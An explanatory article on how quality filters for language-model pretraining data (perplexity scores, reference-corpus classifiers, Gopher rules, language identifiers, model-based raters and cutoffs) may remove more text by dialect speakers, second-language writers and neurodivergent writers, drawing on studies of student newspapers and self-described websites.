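# Do quality filters on training text exclude neurodivergent and nonstandard writers?

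## How text is selected for training a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this mostly in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it processes trillions of words and adjusts its internal numbers to predict them better. Developers take much of this text from the public web and discard most of what they collect. To choose what to keep, they use quality filters, which are automatic rules and models that select documents for the pretraining corpus.

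Quality filters exist for a good reason. In *Data, Data, and Data*, a Stanford lecture, Held shows students a random sample of a web crawl and calls most of it garbage or worse. But a filter that removes odd-looking text may also remove the work of people who write in ways its makers did not anticipate, such as dialect speakers, people writing in a second language, and autistic, dyslexic or otherwise disabled writers. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) warn that quality filters can further marginalize communities whose writing is not usually considered high quality.

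### From web page to corpus

The text usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has run since 2007. By late 2023 it held around 250 billion pages, according to Albalak and colleagues, and was growing by three to five billion a month. Each page arrives as code that includes menus, adverts and cookie notices, so a text extractor first pulls out the main text.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, filtered 96 snapshots of Common Crawl to build a corpus called FineWeb. The team blocked adult sites, kept pages that looked English enough and applied a set of hand-written rules, which left 36 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Removing near-copies of the same page cut the total to 20 trillion, and further rules cut it to 15 trillion. A last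 filter, for educational value, kept 1.3 trillion tokens, which form a separate corpus called FineWeb-Edu.

Language identification, the check for English, comes early in the process. The standard program, fastText, compares short letter sequences in a page with those it has learned for each of 176 languages, and returns a score between 0 and 1. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) reports that it learned them from Wikipedia, a collection of example sentences and a news corpus, so a high English score means that a page resembles the English in those sources. Discarding pages that fastText did not identify as English removed 61.7 percent of the web pages collected for Dolma, another open corpus, most of them presumably in other languages. Some pipelines check the language more than once. *CORTEX* (2026) describes two language identifiers in a row, followed by a quality score that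 marks a page down again for text outside the target language.

### The filter families

The simplest filters apply rules based on counts. DeepMind wrote the best-known set for Gopher, a model it described in 2021. The Gopher rules discard a document with fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000, one with more than one hash sign or ellipsis for every ten words, and one in which repeated lines make up over 30 percent of the text. Other Gopher rules check word length and the presence of common English words. None of the rules depends on a document's subject. For C4, a 2019 corpus, Google used a blunter rule that dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark. When Penedo and colleagues tried that rule by itself, it removed around 30 percent of their tokens. They judged this excessive and wrote a milder version, which removes a document only if at most 12 percent of its lines end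 in punctuation.

A second approach uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text; unusual wording raises it. For CCNet, a pipeline from Facebook, Wenzek and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia to predict each piece of a word from the four before it. They scored every paragraph of their web pages with this model, then sorted the pages in each language from lowest to highest perplexity and split them into three equal parts called head, middle and tail. Journalism and other polished prose ended up in the head. The tail held keyword lists, but also valid text with a vocabulary unlike Wikipedia's, such as speech-like blog comments and forums with their own jargon. Wenzek and colleagues deleted nothing based on this score because they thought some of the tail could be useful, but CC-100, a later corpus built with the same pipeline, includes only the low-perplexity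 text.

Classifier-based filters, such as the one OpenAI built for GPT-3 in 2020, learn from examples instead. OpenAI's reference corpus, the text a filter learns to treat as good, consisted of books, English Wikipedia and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Unfiltered Common Crawl pages served as the bad examples. The classifier then scored the crawl, and OpenAI kept mostly high-scoring pages, though a random element let some low-scoring ones through. Held describes this as keeping the crawl pages that the classifier mistakes for the good examples.

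Newer classifiers have moved away from Wikipedia as the model of good writing. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3, a large model from Meta, rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with instructions to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. They trained a much smaller model to imitate those ratings, ran it over all of FineWeb and kept the pages that scored 3 or more. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the filter for a corpus usually known as DCLM. Its examples of good text were a set of instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The filter keeps the top tenth of the documents it scores. Together with rule-based filtering and the removal of duplicates, it reduced a pool of 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion.

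The DCLM experiments also show that developers have come to define quality by how well text trains a model. A test model averaged 41.0 on 22 benchmark tasks when its training text was chosen with the forum and instruction examples, and 35.7 when Wikipedia supplied the good examples. Human judgments of quality were little help in finding text that trains a model well. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines "quality" as a classifier's prediction of how useful a document is for pretraining, which it describes as a proxy for benchmark scores and not a measure of the document's intrinsic worth. A low score therefore doesn't mean that someone writes badly, but the page is still removed from the training data.

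Toxicity filters, by contrast, are meant to remove text judged offensive or harmful. C4 dropped any page that contained even one word from a public list of obscenities. Dolma combined rules with trained classifiers, and Gopher's developers relied on Google's SafeSearch. Word lists are known to be crude, and the developers of RefinedWeb, a 2023 corpus, objected that they also remove legal and medical pages.

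### What recent pipelines keep

Pipelines documented since 2025 still combine these parts. *FLUX* (2026) describes the core design of existing Common Crawl pipelines as largely homogeneous. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) calls the Gopher rules standard, though Nemotron-CC, a corpus from Nvidia, drops such rules for pages its classifiers have already picked. Old filters also remain in effect because developers reuse finished corpora. The model in *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, was trained partly on FineWeb-Edu, which used a cutoff that removed about 92 percent of FineWeb. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a cutoff of 2 instead of 3 would keep 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many.

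The share of documents kept varies a good deal between developers. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, the report on a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, started with 252.6 billion web documents and cut them to 38.7 billion, or about 15 percent. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, a corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, argue that the customary rules are far too strict. Of the 39.1 billion English documents they had after removing exact copies and blocked sites, the usual Gopher-style rules would have kept 32.6 percent, and their relaxed version kept 87.3 percent. They then used a model to score the remaining pages for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removed any page that fell below the cutoff on any one of the four, which left 23.2 billion. Pages about online communities were rejected at well above the average rate,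 and the main reason for rejection across the corpus was faulty form, such as garbled text or sentence fragments. The Meituan team had loosened the rules chiefly to keep more mathematics and science, and it tracked the losses by subject, not by kind of writer.

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) treats quality mainly as a ranking. Poolside, which builds coding models, found that its earlier, stricter filtering had made it repeat the same good pages too often. Its new score removes 25.8 percent of web samples and recovers roughly 34 percent of the high-quality documents that its older rules and classifiers had excluded. Poolside then draws most of its training text from the highest-ranked of the remaining pages and progressively less from lower ranks. Almost all of a group's writing could therefore pass the filter and still make up very little of the training text.

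All these figures come from developers who publish their methods, and many developers do not. Penedo and colleagues describe data selection as a closely guarded trade secret, even at companies that give their models away. Outsiders mostly have to infer how the training text for the most widely used chatbots was filtered.

### From corpus to chatbot

After pretraining, a language model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further, first on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a reward for good ones.

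In the classic form of preference training, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they like better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores new answers. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Some developers, including the Olmo team, skip the separate reward model for part of this work and train directly on the pairs. Either way, this is the second point in training where judgments about good text affect the model, and here they apply to its own answers. If a reward model scores an answer in dialect lower than the same answer in standard English, the chatbot learns to avoid the dialect, even if the corpus contained a lot of it.

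Developers do much of their alignment work at this stage. Alignment means that a model does what its users and society want. Users differ in how they write and what they want, so a model can serve most of them well and still fail a particular group.

### Who the nonstandard writers are

"Nonstandard" writing differs from the edited English of schools, newspapers and encyclopedias. The term does not mean defective, and the writers it covers have little else in common.

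Dialect speakers follow a grammar of their own. In African American English (AAE), a variety that many African Americans use, "she be working" means she usually works, and "she working" means she is working now. Mainstream American English, the variety that US schools and media treat as standard, has no such contrast in its verb forms. Non-native writers depart from the standard in ways that depend partly on their first language. A Mandarin speaker may leave out "the" because Mandarin has no articles, while a Spanish speaker may add articles where English doesn't use them.

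Neurodivergent people, such as those with autism, ADHD or dyslexia, have minds that work differently from the majority's, but it is hard to identify a writing style they share. Dyslexia shows up mostly in spelling, which a spellchecker may correct before publication. An autistic writer may be unusually literal or detailed, or may write prose indistinguishable from anyone else's. Other disabilities can also affect how people write. A person who types with eye movements may keep messages very short, and a Deaf person whose first language is a sign language may write English as a second language.

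The groups overlap, and the same person writes differently in a job application than in a group chat. A filter evaluates only the text, so it can keep one group member's writing and reject another's, and a result for one group can't be assumed to hold for another. Researchers can often recognize African American English (AAE) from its words and grammar, but they can't tell that a spellchecked page is by a dyslexic author unless they know who wrote it. This is one reason the evidence is strongest for AAE and weakest for neurodivergent writers.

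### Three separate claims

To say that quality filters exclude these writers is to make up to three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Quality filters could exclude a group by removing a larger share of its text than of other people's. Researchers can measure this by comparing retention rates, the share of each group's documents that a filter keeps. If a filter keeps 20 percent of pages by a comparison group and 10 percent of pages by dialect speakers, the retention ratio is 0.5. Any ratio below 1 means that the filter removes a larger share of the dialect speakers' pages. Testing this requires text whose authors, or at least whose dialect, the researcher knows.

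If filters exclude neurodivergent and nonstandard writers, the cause may be their style, but topic and length are also plausible explanations. A group that writes mainly short comments will lose text to the Gopher minimum word count whatever its grammar, and a filter for educational value will reject diaries in any dialect. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found in *AboutMe* that some quality classifiers behave much like topic filters. To isolate the effect of style, a researcher has to vary the style while keeping content and length the same. The cause affects the choice of remedy, since lowering the minimum word count would not help a writer whose text is rejected for its grammar.

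The remaining claim is that removing this text makes models serve the group worse, for instance by misunderstanding its members, or describe them less accurately. Poor performance on a dialect does not establish this, because text in that dialect may have been scarce from the start. Held points out that the web is already skewed before filtering. Removing much of a group's text also does not guarantee harm, because a small share of several trillion tokens may still be enough to learn from. The direct test is to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the filtered-out text, then compare how well they serve the people who wrote it.

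## What the scoring methods predict

The way a filter calculates its scores shows which kinds of writing it is likely to rate lower, before anyone runs it on real pages. It also shows how much a small difference in scores can grow over a whole pipeline.

### Perplexity

A language model works through a text from left to right and gives every possible next word a probability. Perplexity is the exponential of minus the mean log probability of the words that actually come next:

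perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

Here N is the number of words, p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the first word, and so on. (Real models usually use tokens instead of whole words.) If every word had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2.

Suppose a model gives the four words of "He is at home" the probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The perplexity is then about 2.7. In AAE, "He at home" means the same thing, because the grammar lets speakers leave out "is" here. But the model gives "at" a probability of only 0.02 after "He", so the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.02 and 0.2, and the perplexity is about 7.9. These invented probabilities show how one unexpected word can triple the perplexity of a short sentence, but only experiments with paired sentences can show how real models treat the two dialects.

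On a longer page, the effect depends on how often such words occur. In a text of 100 words, one word with a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.5 raises the perplexity by about 3 percent, and ten of them raise it by 38 percent. Dropping an occasional "is" therefore has little effect under this kind of filter, but a page written in AAE throughout could rank much higher in perplexity.

The result also depends on what text the scoring model was trained on. A model trained on plenty of AAE might give "at" a probability of 0.3 after "He", which would lower the perplexity of "He at home" to 3.2. Perplexity therefore measures how much a page differs from the model's training text, such as Wikipedia.

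Models usually split a rare misspelling into several tokens, some of them improbable in that position, so a dyslexic writer's page would probably score worse before a spellcheck than after it. The formula gives no specific prediction for autistic writers, because they have no known shared style.

*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that is related to perplexity but takes less computation. It ignores word order and looks up only how common each token is in the whole corpus. It then computes the mean and spread of these frequencies for each document and discards the documents farthest from the median. When the researchers mixed Chinese Wikipedia text into an English corpus at 1 percent of its size, the mean-frequency test flagged nearly all of the Chinese text as noise. Once the Chinese text exceeded 20 percent, the test flagged it no more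 often than chance, although it was equally well written in both cases. An English dialect would stand out far less because it shares most of its words with the rest of the corpus. But leaving out very common words such as "the" and "is" would shift a document's mean frequency in the same direction as the Chinese text's, which could affect some second-language writing and the clipped messages of people who type with difficulty.

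### Classifiers trained on a reference corpus

Li and colleagues built the DCLM filter by training a fastText classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. The classifier learns which words are more common in one half than in the other.

A simplified classifier shows how word frequencies become a score. Suppose "thus" is three times as common in the reference corpus as on the web, and "I" is only a quarter as common. A page starts with even odds of belonging to the reference corpus. One "thus" multiplies the odds by 3, for a score of 0.75, and one "I" multiplies them by 0.25, for a score of 0.20. A page with both has odds of 0.75 to 1 and a score of 0.43. Real classifiers learn the weights of all words together, and many also count pairs of neighbouring words, so "he at" can affect the score in addition to "he" and "at".

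Any difference between the two collections can affect the score, including topic, pronouns and spelling. The word "enzyme" is more common in an encyclopedia than on the average web page, encyclopedias avoid "I" and "you", and copy editors remove most misspellings. The classifier adds the effects of these differences into a single score, so an article about enzymes written in AAE might easily outscore a diary in flawless mainstream English.

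Length can also matter. If each word on a page favours the reference corpus by a factor of only 1.02, 50 words multiply the odds by 2.7 and 500 words multiply them by about 20,000. Two pages with the same mix of words could then fall on different sides of a strict cutoff because one is longer. FastText averages over the words of a page, which weakens this effect, but Held lists both length and topic as biases of the type of filter used for GPT-3.

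Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the general form. For an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of good and ordinary documents,

score = p_ref / (p_ref + p_web)

where p_ref is the probability of the document in the reference corpus and p_web is its probability on the web. The score rises with the ratio of the two. A dialect expression that is equally rare in both places does no damage, although it would raise the perplexity under a model trained on the reference corpus. The expression lowers the score if it is rare in the reference corpus but fairly common on the web, which is what one would expect of informal writing that editors remove.

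The formula also means that a page's score can change when only the comparison text changes. *AutoData* (2026) reuses DCLM's examples of good text but replaces the ordinary web pages with documents from ClimbMix, an already curated corpus. If the new comparison text contains less dialect than the old, dialect words count less against a page.

Nait Saada and colleagues then tested whether such a filter selects text like its reference corpus. They trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly selective portions of a web corpus, using several reference sets. Stricter selection generally improved answers to school science questions, but it often made the models worse at predicting the reference corpus. With two of the reference sets, the strictest selections did worse at this than no selection.

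To find out why, Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set into tenths by classifier score. Models trained on strictly selected text got better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth, which resembles ordinary web pages. They conclude that the scores track something closer to similarity of style or subject than to quality in a deeper sense. Adding dialect writing to a strict filter's reference corpus to make the filter fairer may therefore bring little benefit to similar pages if the added text still looks like the ordinary web in most other respects.

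### Ratings by a language model

Filters such as the one for FineWeb-Edu start with written instructions instead of a reference corpus, and a model follows them to rate text. In a recent German version, described in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), Llama 3.3 rated 500,000 pages for coherence, information value and educational quality, and three small models each learned to predict one of the ratings.

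In principle, a rater can be instructed to judge content separately from style, which a filter based on word frequencies can't do. A rater asked about educational value could give full marks to a clear explanation of fractions in African American English. The result depends on the wording of the instructions and on how the rater applies them. On the scale that Penedo and colleagues used for FineWeb-Edu, a page can earn its second point even if it is disorganized and incoherent, but the fourth requires "a clear and consistent writing style". Writing in dialect can be clear and consistent, so the wording doesn't penalize it, but a rater that mistook nonstandard grammar for carelessness would.

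Other instructions are stricter about grammar. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) uses a rewritten scale that gives one of its five points to text that has a recognizable structure and is mostly coherent and "syntactically correct". A rater that applied the rules of mainstream English could withhold this point from AAE or learner English, however educational the page was. If this scale were used with FineWeb-Edu's cutoff of 3, losing the point would exclude a page that would otherwise score exactly 3. The scale also gives a point for readability and simplicity, which might help people who write plainly.

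The small model can also base its scores on any feature that tends to accompany a high rating. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) tests this by rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia and comparing FineWeb-Edu scores before and after. Three people then used the original instructions to rate each of the 100 pages whose scores changed most. Their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a large Llama model. Because these pages were chosen for their large score changes, the typical gap is probably smaller. The results show that style can change an "educational" score, although a rewrite may also change how a page is organized.

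Developers may not need to reward polished style. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in the QuRating experiment, selecting pages for their writing style produced the lowest perplexity of any criterion but little improvement on later tasks over choosing pages at random. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) applies the FineWeb-Edu instructions to other languages and changes only the information about language, so any bias in the wording could carry over to those languages.

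### Cutoffs and repeated filtering

A score does nothing to a page until someone sets a cutoff, and a strict cutoff turns small differences in scores into large differences in what survives. Suppose two groups of writers, A and B, both have scores that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread, and that the mean for Group B is 0.3 standard deviations lower. This is a modest gap. If one picked a page at random from each group, the Group B page would still have the higher score 42 percent of the time. With a single cutoff for everyone, the outcome would be:

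| Share of Group A kept | Share of Group B kept | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 0.93 |
| 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 |
| 1% | 0.43% | 0.43 |

The ratio falls because a strict cutoff lies far out in the upper tail of both curves, where the curves drop quickly and a small shift between them makes a large relative difference in the share above the cutoff. This happens even when both groups are treated the same.

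This result depends on the two groups' scores being equally spread out. If Group B's scores were 30 percent more spread out, a cutoff that keeps half of Group A's text would keep 41 percent of Group B's, but a cutoff that keeps 1 percent of Group A's would keep 2.2 percent of Group B's. A group with more varied scores can therefore lose more of its text than the other group under a loose filter and less under a strict one. Average scores alone are not enough to predict how much of a group's text a filter will remove.

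Developers choose strict cutoffs because they often improve benchmark scores. In the DCLM experiments, the average score fell from 41.0 to 39.8 when the filter kept the top 15 percent of documents instead of the top 10 percent, and to 38.7 when it kept the top 20 percent. This advantage may not last as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that a model with a billion parameters reached its lowest prediction error on the unfiltered pool, but unfiltered text did better only when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

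A softer cutoff narrows the gap between groups. Albalak and colleagues explain that OpenAI kept a page for GPT-3 whenever a random number was greater than 1 minus the page's score, so for a page scoring 0.2 the number had to be above 0.8. In the example with equal spreads, if random noise as widely spread as the scores were added before applying the cutoff, a filter that kept 10 percent of Group A would keep 6.8 percent of Group B instead of 5.7 percent. A softer cutoff also lets more spam through.

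When a pipeline applies several filters in a row, their effects multiply. If a language check, a set of rules, a toxicity filter and a quality classifier each have a retention ratio of 0.8 and act independently, the final ratio is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. A group that wrote 1 percent of the pages in the crawl would then have written about 0.4 percent of the corpus, although no single filter has an especially large effect.

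Real filters overlap. Unusual spelling can lower both a language score and a quality score, so the same page may fail both filters. If all four filters rejected exactly the same pages, the final ratio would stay at 0.8. Researchers can account for the overlap by measuring each filter only on the pages that reached it. Those ratios multiply to give the exact final ratio, even if the filters aren't independent.

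### Perplexity filters that keep different text

Some developers use perplexity filters to keep the most predictable text, while others keep a middle band or the least predictable half, so these filters don't always work against unusual writing.

The case for predictable text goes back to CCNet. Wenzek and colleagues divided their English pages into thirds by predictability and trained word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings, on each third. The embeddings scored 77.9 on an analogy test for the most predictable third and 62.0 for the least predictable. Li and colleagues also tested keeping predictable (low-perplexity) text, using a scoring model trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. This raised the average benchmark score from 27.5 to 29.0, while selecting text with their fastText classifier gave 30.2.

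Very predictable text can also be poor, since a page that repeats one phrase is easy to predict. In *BERTIN*, de la Rosa, Ponferrada and colleagues (2022) therefore favoured the middle of the perplexity range when they cut 416 million Spanish web documents to about 50 million. They gave documents at both extremes a smaller chance of selection rather than removing them all. They also warned that perplexity could introduce unwanted biases if it correlated with another property of the text, such as length.

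Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, compared models trained on the lowest, middle or highest part of the perplexity range in a Common Crawl sample that had already passed basic filters. The middle generally worked best and the lowest part worst. With the best of their models for scoring perplexity, training on only the middle half improved prediction of unseen web text by about 1 percent over training on everything. The pages were cleaner to begin with and the test was different, so this doesn't flatly contradict the CCNet result.

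Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, found that the best perplexity band to keep depends on the corpus. The middle half worked best for Dolma, which is mostly web pages, and the least predictable half worked best for the Pile, which is only about 16 percent general web pages. Keeping that half of the Pile nearly doubled the share of some web sources and cut the shares of scientific papers and computer code to a third or less. Because their scoring model was trained on a random sample of the same corpus, they interpret its perplexity as a measure of difficulty, whereas perplexity from a model trained on Wikipedia measures closeness to curated text.

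| Recipe | What the scoring model learned from | Text kept |
|---|---|---|
| CC-100 | Wikipedia | Most predictable |
| Li and colleagues, perplexity test | Wikipedia, books and scientific papers | Most predictable |
| de la Rosa and colleagues | Spanish Wikipedia | Mostly the middle |
| Marion and colleagues, best result | Large web-scale corpus | Middle |
| Ankner and colleagues, Dolma | Sample of Dolma | Middle half |
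| Ankner and colleagues, Pile | Sample of the Pile | Least predictable half |
| Seo and colleagues, perplexity test | Sample of Dolma | Middle half |
| *AutoData*, perplexity test | General-purpose model (Qwen2.5) | Middle |

Which band of perplexity a filter keeps can determine whether it removes a writer's page. If a page in heavy dialect has a higher perplexity than 85 percent of the corpus, a filter that keeps the least predictable half keeps the page, but one that keeps the middle half or the most predictable half removes it. A page with milder dialect features, at the 65th percentile, is kept by both the middle-half and least-predictable-half filters. Plain, formulaic prose at the 10th percentile is kept only by the filter for the most predictable half. Some second-language writing may be in this position, since essays by non-native writers can have unusually low perplexity.

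A model's average score can also rise while its score in one area falls. When Seo and colleagues kept only the middle half of the training text by perplexity, a model's average score across 20 benchmarks rose from 5.8 to 8.2, but its score on symbolic problems, such as arithmetic and code, fell from 13.2 to 7.9. They suspect that the filter removed small but useful amounts of mathematics and programming text. A filter could remove dialect writing in the same way, and benchmarks like these would not reveal the loss.

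Some newer methods have no fixed preference. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes a shift toward methods that choose text based on the model's current state during training. Such a method might rank a page in AAE high while the model still predicts the dialect badly, then rank it lower once the model has learned the patterns. It might also rank the page low throughout if the developer's target tasks contain only mainstream English.

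## Filters rerun on writing whose authors are known

The arithmetic of a filter suggests which writing it will score lower, but measuring how much lower requires real text. Web crawls rarely record who wrote a page, so comparing groups of writers means finding text that comes with information about them. Two teams ran copies of widely used filters on such text, one using student newspapers and the other using websites whose owners describe themselves.

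### The GPT-3 filter and high-school newspapers

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's published description. They trained it on 240 million words of good examples and 240 million words of unfiltered Common Crawl. The good examples included a public imitation of WebText in place of the original. The filter scores each text from 0 to 1, and it sorted unseen text into the two kinds with about 92 percent accuracy.

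The team then collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high-school newspapers published between 2010 and 2019. Student papers are useful here because they are all roughly the same kind of publication, and because the researchers could use each school's address to look up how wealthy, educated and rural the surrounding area was.

Student articles generally scored lower than professional news, but their scores varied widely. A profile of a graduating student, with advice to drink coffee and "turn in your dang work", scored 0.001. An article about the football player Colin Kaepernick and a Nike advertising campaign scored 0.99.

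To find out what drove the scores, the team ran a regression on 10,000 opinion pieces. A regression estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and doubling the length raised it by 9. Topic mattered more than either. A piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and a piece about sport scored 25 points higher. A student's short personal essay about food was therefore at a disadvantage because of its length, pronouns and topic, regardless of its grammar.

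The comparison between schools used each paper's average score and covered 968 schools. The coefficient for the rural share of the county's population was −0.069, so a school in an entirely rural county would score 6.9 points lower than one in an entirely urban county. The coefficient for the share of local adults with a university degree was +0.059. Higher home values and more students also went with higher scores, and public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones.

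Each of these effects is modest, but they can add up. The table applies the published coefficients to two invented public schools:

| Characteristic | School A | School B | Predicted advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural share of county | 0% | 80% | 5.5 points |
| Adults with a degree | 60% | 20% | 2.4 points |
| Median home value | $800,000 | $100,000 | 3.0 points |
| Number of students | 2,000 | 250 | 1.8 points |
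| **Total** | | | **12.7 points** |

With 15 students per teacher at both schools, the predicted averages are roughly 0.36 and 0.23. Real schools vary a lot around these predictions, since all the school characteristics in the regression together explain 14 percent of the variation between schools (R² = 0.14).

The regression also doesn't show which features of the articles lowered the scores. It has no variables for topic or length, although both strongly affected the scores of the opinion pieces. If rural papers ran shorter articles, or more announcements and fewer political columns, their averages would be lower even if their students wrote in the same style as everyone else.

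When the researchers added the racial makeup of each school to the analysis, the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect. This is weak evidence about African American English, because a Black student may well write in mainstream American English for the school paper. When the researchers instead added the 2016 Republican vote share, the rural coefficient shrank to −0.021 and was no longer significant. Rural counties tend to vote Republican, so the two effects are hard to separate in this data. The share of adults with degrees remained significant in both versions.

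The design can show that a filter gives systematically different scores to the same kind of publication from different places. The researchers did not know individual students' backgrounds, so they can't draw conclusions about individual students. The sample leaves out schools with no online newspaper and, probably, some rich schools that built their own websites.

### The same scores against human judgments

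Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with three measures of what people value in writing and found poor agreement with all three. Closer agreement might have made the lower scores defensible.

To test whether the scores reflected factual accuracy, the researchers compared about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable with 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable, and found no significant difference. One article from an unreliable site, which described the Covid pandemic as a government deception, scored 0.98. To test whether the scores reflected literary merit, they scored books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. The poetry and plays scored lower than the non-fiction, and lower even than self-published fan fiction.

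In the third test, the most relevant to people writing in a second language, the team scored 12,100 essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), which non-native speakers take to prove their proficiency. The correlation between the examiners' grades and the filter's scores was only 0.12, so the grade accounts for little more than 1 percent of the variation in scores. The essay question mattered far more, and question and grade together explained 71 percent of the variation. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while essays on whether it is best to travel in a group with a guide averaged 0.05, perhaps because people answered with stories about their own holidays.

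Within this sample, weaker English lowered a writer's score very little, which is evidence against the idea that this kind of filter works as a grammar test. But no native speakers answered the same questions, so the test can't show whether non-native writers as a group score lower than native ones. The result also doesn't apply to AI-text detectors, which measure something else and have wrongly flagged TOEFL essays as AI-written.

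### Ten filters on 10 million websites

Lucy and colleagues studied a much wider range of writers and filters. They searched Common Crawl for English-language websites with an "about" page and found 10.3 million. From each about page they extracted the site's main topic, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, the owner's occupation or other social role, and a country. They then ran the filters on another randomly chosen page from each site.

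Four of the ten filters were classifiers that differed only in their reference corpus: the GPT-3 mix, pages linked from Reddit, pages cited by Wikipedia, or Wikipedia itself. The fifth measured perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia, the sixth was the Gopher rules, and the remaining four were language identifiers. Because developers choose different cutoffs, Lucy and colleagues simulated two for most of the filters: a strict one that keeps only the top tenth of pages, and a lenient one that removes only the bottom tenth. If a filter's scores were unrelated to topic, each tenth would contain 10 percent of every topic's pages.

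| Filter | Topic with the largest share in the top tenth | Topic with the largest share in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, GPT-3 mix | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% |
| Classifier, Reddit links | News and media, 32% | Real estate, 20% |
| Classifier, pages cited by Wikipedia | News and media, 28% | Blogs, 21% |
| Classifier, Wikipedia | Research and universities, 26% | Cleaning and repair, 22% |
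| Perplexity, Wikipedia | Law, 24% | Fashion, 24% |
| Language identification, fastText | Blogs, 22% | Fashion, 21% |

The classifiers gave higher scores to the subjects that dominate their reference corpora. Reddit users and Wikipedia editors link to a lot of news, so three of the classifiers ranked news sites at the top. The Gopher rules have no reference corpus, but they also removed some topics more than others. They removed 47 percent of pages from fashion sites and 19 percent from law sites, most often because the pages were too short.

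The effect of filtering on blogs depends on the cutoff. With the GPT-3 mix, 16 percent of blog pages scored in the top tenth and 16 percent in the bottom tenth. Blog scores vary more than the average site's, so blogs make up a larger share of the text when a strict filter keeps only the top tenth and a smaller share when a lenient one removes only the bottom tenth. Blogs were also the topic that one classifier removed most and the topic on which fastText had the highest confidence, so filters do not treat informal personal writing consistently.

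Filters built from the same source can also disagree. Across the 50 topics, scores from the Wikipedia classifier had a correlation of only 0.38 with Wikipedia perplexity scores, while the perplexity scores had a correlation of 0.86 with those of fastText. Lucy and colleagues found lists of product names and specifications on pages from the topics that scored badly for English. A model trained on encyclopedia sentences would also predict such lists badly, which may explain the agreement between perplexity and fastText. A result about dialect from one Wikipedia-based filter may therefore not hold for another.

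The differences between topics also appear between occupations. Under the GPT-3 mix, 38 percent of pages from news correspondents' sites scored in the top tenth, while 33 percent of home inspectors' pages scored in the bottom tenth. The Wikipedia classifier put about a fifth of the pages from people who called themselves "momma" or "mommy" in the bottom tenth. Using more of an occupation's typical vocabulary raised scores further for occupations that already scored well, but not for those at the bottom.

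Lucy and colleagues also compared the scores with survey ratings of each occupation's prestige. The correlations for the four classifiers and the perplexity filter were statistically significant but small, ranging from 0.17 to 0.23, so prestige accounts for about 3 to 5 percent of the variation in scores between roles. Part of this link presumably comes from subject matter, since law and research are both prestigious occupations and encyclopedic topics. Salary predicted scores less well and correlated significantly only with perplexity and the Gopher rules.

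### English pages from Asia

Language identification produced the clearest geographical difference. One identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a site associated with Eastern Asia as a page from one associated with Northern Europe. Topic again explains part of the difference, because almost 30 percent of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a cluster about industrial equipment and product quality, which scored badly everywhere. But when Lucy and colleagues held topic and length constant, Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent with all four identifiers.

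Their coefficients for fastText imply that a page from Asia scores about 0.26 standard deviations lower than a comparable page from the United Kingdom. That gap is slightly smaller than the one between Groups A and B in the earlier example, so a lenient cutoff would remove a noticeably larger share of pages from Asia than from the United Kingdom, but would still keep most of them.

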